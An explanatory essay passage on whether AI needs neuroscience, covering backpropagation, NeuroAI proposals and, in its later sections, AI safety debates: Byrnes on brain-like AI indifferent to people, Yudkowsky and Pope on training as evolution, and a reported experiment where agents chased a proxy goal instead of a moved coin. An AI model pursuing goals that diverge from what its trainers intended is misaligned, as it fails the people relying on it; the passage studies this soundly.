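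Universities Canada's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes Hinton as saying that the brain's algorithm is "possibly not as good" as the one deep networks use. He says backpropagation works only if the network has a perfect model of itself, which he thinks the brain lacks. The success of sign symmetry on ImageNet suggests that the model need not be perfect, so a brain with rough knowledge of its own connections might not be at much of a disadvantage.

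Much of what remains is a judgement about engineering. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, told the same panel that the leading systems had been diverging from the brain, and that he had realised this four or five years earlier, as larger models kept improving predictably. That judgement doesn't depend on any claim about how the cortex works. The claim that backpropagation is a better algorithm than the brain's does, and nobody has identified the brain's algorithm.

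### The argument that biology must come first

If nobody knows how the cortex learns, both camps may have reached their conclusions too soon. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, says nobody knows whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, or what it would be learning to predict if it did (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel, 2025). A language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Marblestone thinks each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, as if a language model could fill in a gap anywhere in a sentence without special training.

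These questions are hard to answer separately, so he wants to make neuroscience as a whole more powerful. He values connectomes because they would supply "a huge number of additional constraints" on theories of learning. He also mentions the more radical position of the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who thinks the concepts of psychology and AI are the wrong ones and that researchers should build a new vocabulary starting from the brain.

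The strict version of the argument, that we can't assess artificial systems until we understand biological ones, goes further than Marblestone does. He has no strong view that language models will fall short, and he concedes that his kind of research would matter little if AI transforms the world within a few years, though his own guess was closer to ten years.

One way to test the strict version is to imagine that an experiment settled the question tomorrow, and showed that the cortex runs a close relative of backpropagation. No model would become better or worse at anything as a result. Our opinion would change only about claims that mention the brain:

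| Claim | What would settle it | Does it need neuroscience? |
|---|---|---|
| A model can prove theorems, or deceives its users | Tests of the model | No |
| More data will keep improving a model | Training runs of several sizes | No |
| Children need fewer words than models | Records of what children hear and can say | No, but it needs studies of children |
| Children need fewer words because of their learning rule | The children's rule, and a trial of several rules on the same words | Yes |
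| A network encodes pictures as the visual cortex does | Recordings from the cortex | Yes |
| Backpropagation is a better rule than the cortex's | The cortex's rule, and a trial of both on the same problem | Yes |

In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) draw a similar distinction between using artificial networks as scientific instruments for studying the mind and using them as engineering tools. Only people who use them as scientific instruments need to explain how the networks resemble the brain.

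Testing a model directly can still be hard. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the MIT panel that when a chatbot solves a difficult mathematics problem, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or seen something similar in training. Psychologists and neuroscientists can help. Hassabis wants many more behavioural tests under strict controls, and described Psych Lab, a virtual laboratory DeepMind had built for this purpose, with some early tests modelled on experiments with rats. These methods come from the study of animals but don't depend on any theory of how animals' synapses change.

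### The argument that brain research is the best route to better AI

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that brain research can improve AI. As evidence, they cite studies of the visual cortex, which inspired convolutional networks, and studies of animal learning, which inspired reinforcement learning. They also point to abilities that animals had and machines lacked, writing that no AI system at the time could fetch a chess set from a shelf, set up the pieces and play, and that none could build a nest or care for young.

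In the proposed "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. Its proposers expect most of the work to be matching animals' perception and movement, after which the step to human intelligence would be "considerably smaller".

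Another co-author, Jeff Hawkins, founded Numenta to study the neocortex. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each learning its own models of objects through movement, and that truly intelligent machines will have to work on the same principles. Numenta's Subutai Ahmad took part in Microsoft Research's discussion *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, which compares language models with a brain that never stops learning.

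Neuroscience has contributed to AI, and even those who expect little more from it agree. Hinton told the MIT panel that nobody would have explored neural networks without neuroscience. He also credited it with dropout, a training method that switches off random units, and with the simple nonlinearity that replaces negative sums with zero. But he thinks AI may already have taken most of what it could from the brain, and Hassabis thinks neuroscience's influence may have peaked. Sutskever allowed for perhaps one to three more big ideas, though he warned that it takes great skill to tell which facts about the brain matter.

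Transformers, the most important recent design, are a difficult case for the argument. Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks, the family that includes transformers, as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. Yet a year later Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), who hosts a neuroscience and AI podcast, that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" because they bear so little resemblance to anything he expects to find in a brain.

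There is also reason to doubt that animal skills must come first. Sutton holds a similar view, and told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Hinton recalled asking the psychologist Steven Pinker whether complete knowledge of the rat would take us more than halfway, and Pinker said much less. AI has developed in roughly the opposite order, acquiring language and mathematics before the ability to move like a squirrel. Hassabis compares the internet to the coal and oil of the Industrial Revolution, a store that already existed for engineers to use. Machines may therefore have skipped a stage that evolution could not. This doesn't refute the proposal as a plan for robots, which have no comparable store of recorded movement, but it weakens the claim that the shared animal abilities are the main obstacle to everything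 else.

To show that brain research is the *best* route, its supporters would have to compare it with alternatives such as more computation, better data or new engineering techniques, not only point to its past successes.

Opinions differ on how close the two fields now are. In The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the neuroscientist David Sussillo describes the fields' "divergent paths" and where they might still meet. Sussillo, another co-author of the 2023 proposal, spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. An illustration caption in the article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports, from a citation analysis, that the connection between the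 fields is real and gaining momentum. Both may be right, since researchers can cite one another more often while companies build systems that look less and less like brains.

### Inborn drives and the safety of brain-like AI

Zador told Middlebrooks that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend, is in a sense the most fundamental thing to learn from biology. The most detailed proposal about what to learn comes from Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. He presented it in a 2022 series of essays on the safety of brain-like AI, and Marblestone explained it to Patel.

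Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, builds up knowledge from experience. A Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inborn reactions and supplies the rewards. The puzzle is how genes could make a person care about things that evolution never met, such as the good opinion of a famous scientist. In Marblestone's example of a spider, the answer goes like this:

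1. The superior colliculus, a visual area beneath the cortex, detects a small dark thing moving quickly towards the body. The person flinches, and the flinch counts as a bad outcome.
2. Neurons in the amygdala learn to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the brain shortly before it.
3. Their inputs include concepts that the cortex has learned, so hearing "there's a spider on your back" comes to set off the prediction too.
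4. The person now wants to avoid situations that the inborn detector could never have recognised.

The same process could connect an inborn shame reaction to the thought of offending that scientist.

Byrnes worries that a machine may need only a few such drives, perhaps little more than curiosity, to become highly capable, but many more to develop anything like human kindness. Engineers could then unintentionally build a powerful brain-like system that is indifferent to people.

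Some of the premises about the brain are well supported. Animals have inborn detectors and reactions, and in eyeblink conditioning they learn to anticipate an inborn reaction. The extension to friendship, status and shame is much less certain. Marblestone, who admires the theory, calls it very speculative and finds it hard to say what the next experiment should be. The argument also depends on engineers building systems that learn mainly from reward, as brains do in Byrnes's account. Today's language models learn a great deal of human behaviour from human text before anyone rewards them, and Marblestone grants that a pretrained model may not need the same drives. The argument hardly depends on whether the cortex uses backpropagation.

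### Evolution or lifetime learning

AI safety researchers also disagree about which biological process network training resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who use contraception and mostly don't care how many copies of their genes survive. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argued that training an AI on an exact goal likewise does not ensure that the AI will pursue that goal once its circumstances change.

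Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that training is better compared to what a person learns in a lifetime than to evolution. Evolution selected genes, which set up a learning process and some rewards, and that process then shaped the mind, whereas training adjusts the network directly. Byrnes had raised a related objection in 2021, arguing that people will write the learning algorithm themselves instead of evolving it, though he does not find this reassuring.

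| | Evolution | A person's lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Synapses | Weights |
| Feedback | How many descendants survive | Rewards and errors throughout life | A slope for every weight at every step |
| What results | Drives and a way of learning | Knowledge, habits and goals | Knowledge, habits and possibly goals |

Pope's comparison is the better one on directness of feedback. Evolution gets something close to one score per life, and its results must fit in a genome too small to list a brain's connections. Gradient descent gives each weight its own correction, so it can shape a network's contents in far more detail.

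A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument holds. His premises about people are hardly in doubt, and they do not depend on a theory of how synapses learn. The human case is enough to show that an optimising process *can* produce a mind whose aims differ from the ones it selected for. The argument that this is *likely* in AI depends on training resembling evolution in the respects that matter, and the table gives reasons to doubt that it does.

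Pope relies more heavily on neuroscience. Human values are a good guide to what training produces only if people acquire them largely by learning from rewards, and if that learning is enough like gradient descent to have similar results. Dopamine research partly supports the first condition, though drives such as hunger and fear are inborn. The second has little support, because nobody knows the learning rule of the cortex, and dopamine alone is a much coarser signal than a gradient.

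Even if Pope is right, the comparison with lifetime learning is only partly reassuring. A child whose parents praise her for sharing toys may come to care about her friends, praise, or looking generous, and all three motives would have earned the same praise. Many adults would refuse a drug they knew would be intensely rewarding. Both comparisons therefore suggest that a learner's goals can differ from the signal that trained it, but they have different implications for how large and how predictable the difference will be.

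Researchers can study that question in networks without relying on either comparison. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and others trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. During training, the researchers had rewarded the agents for reaching the coin, but heading right had earned the reward just as reliably. The agents pursued the coin far more often when the researchers placed it at random in even a small share of the training levels.
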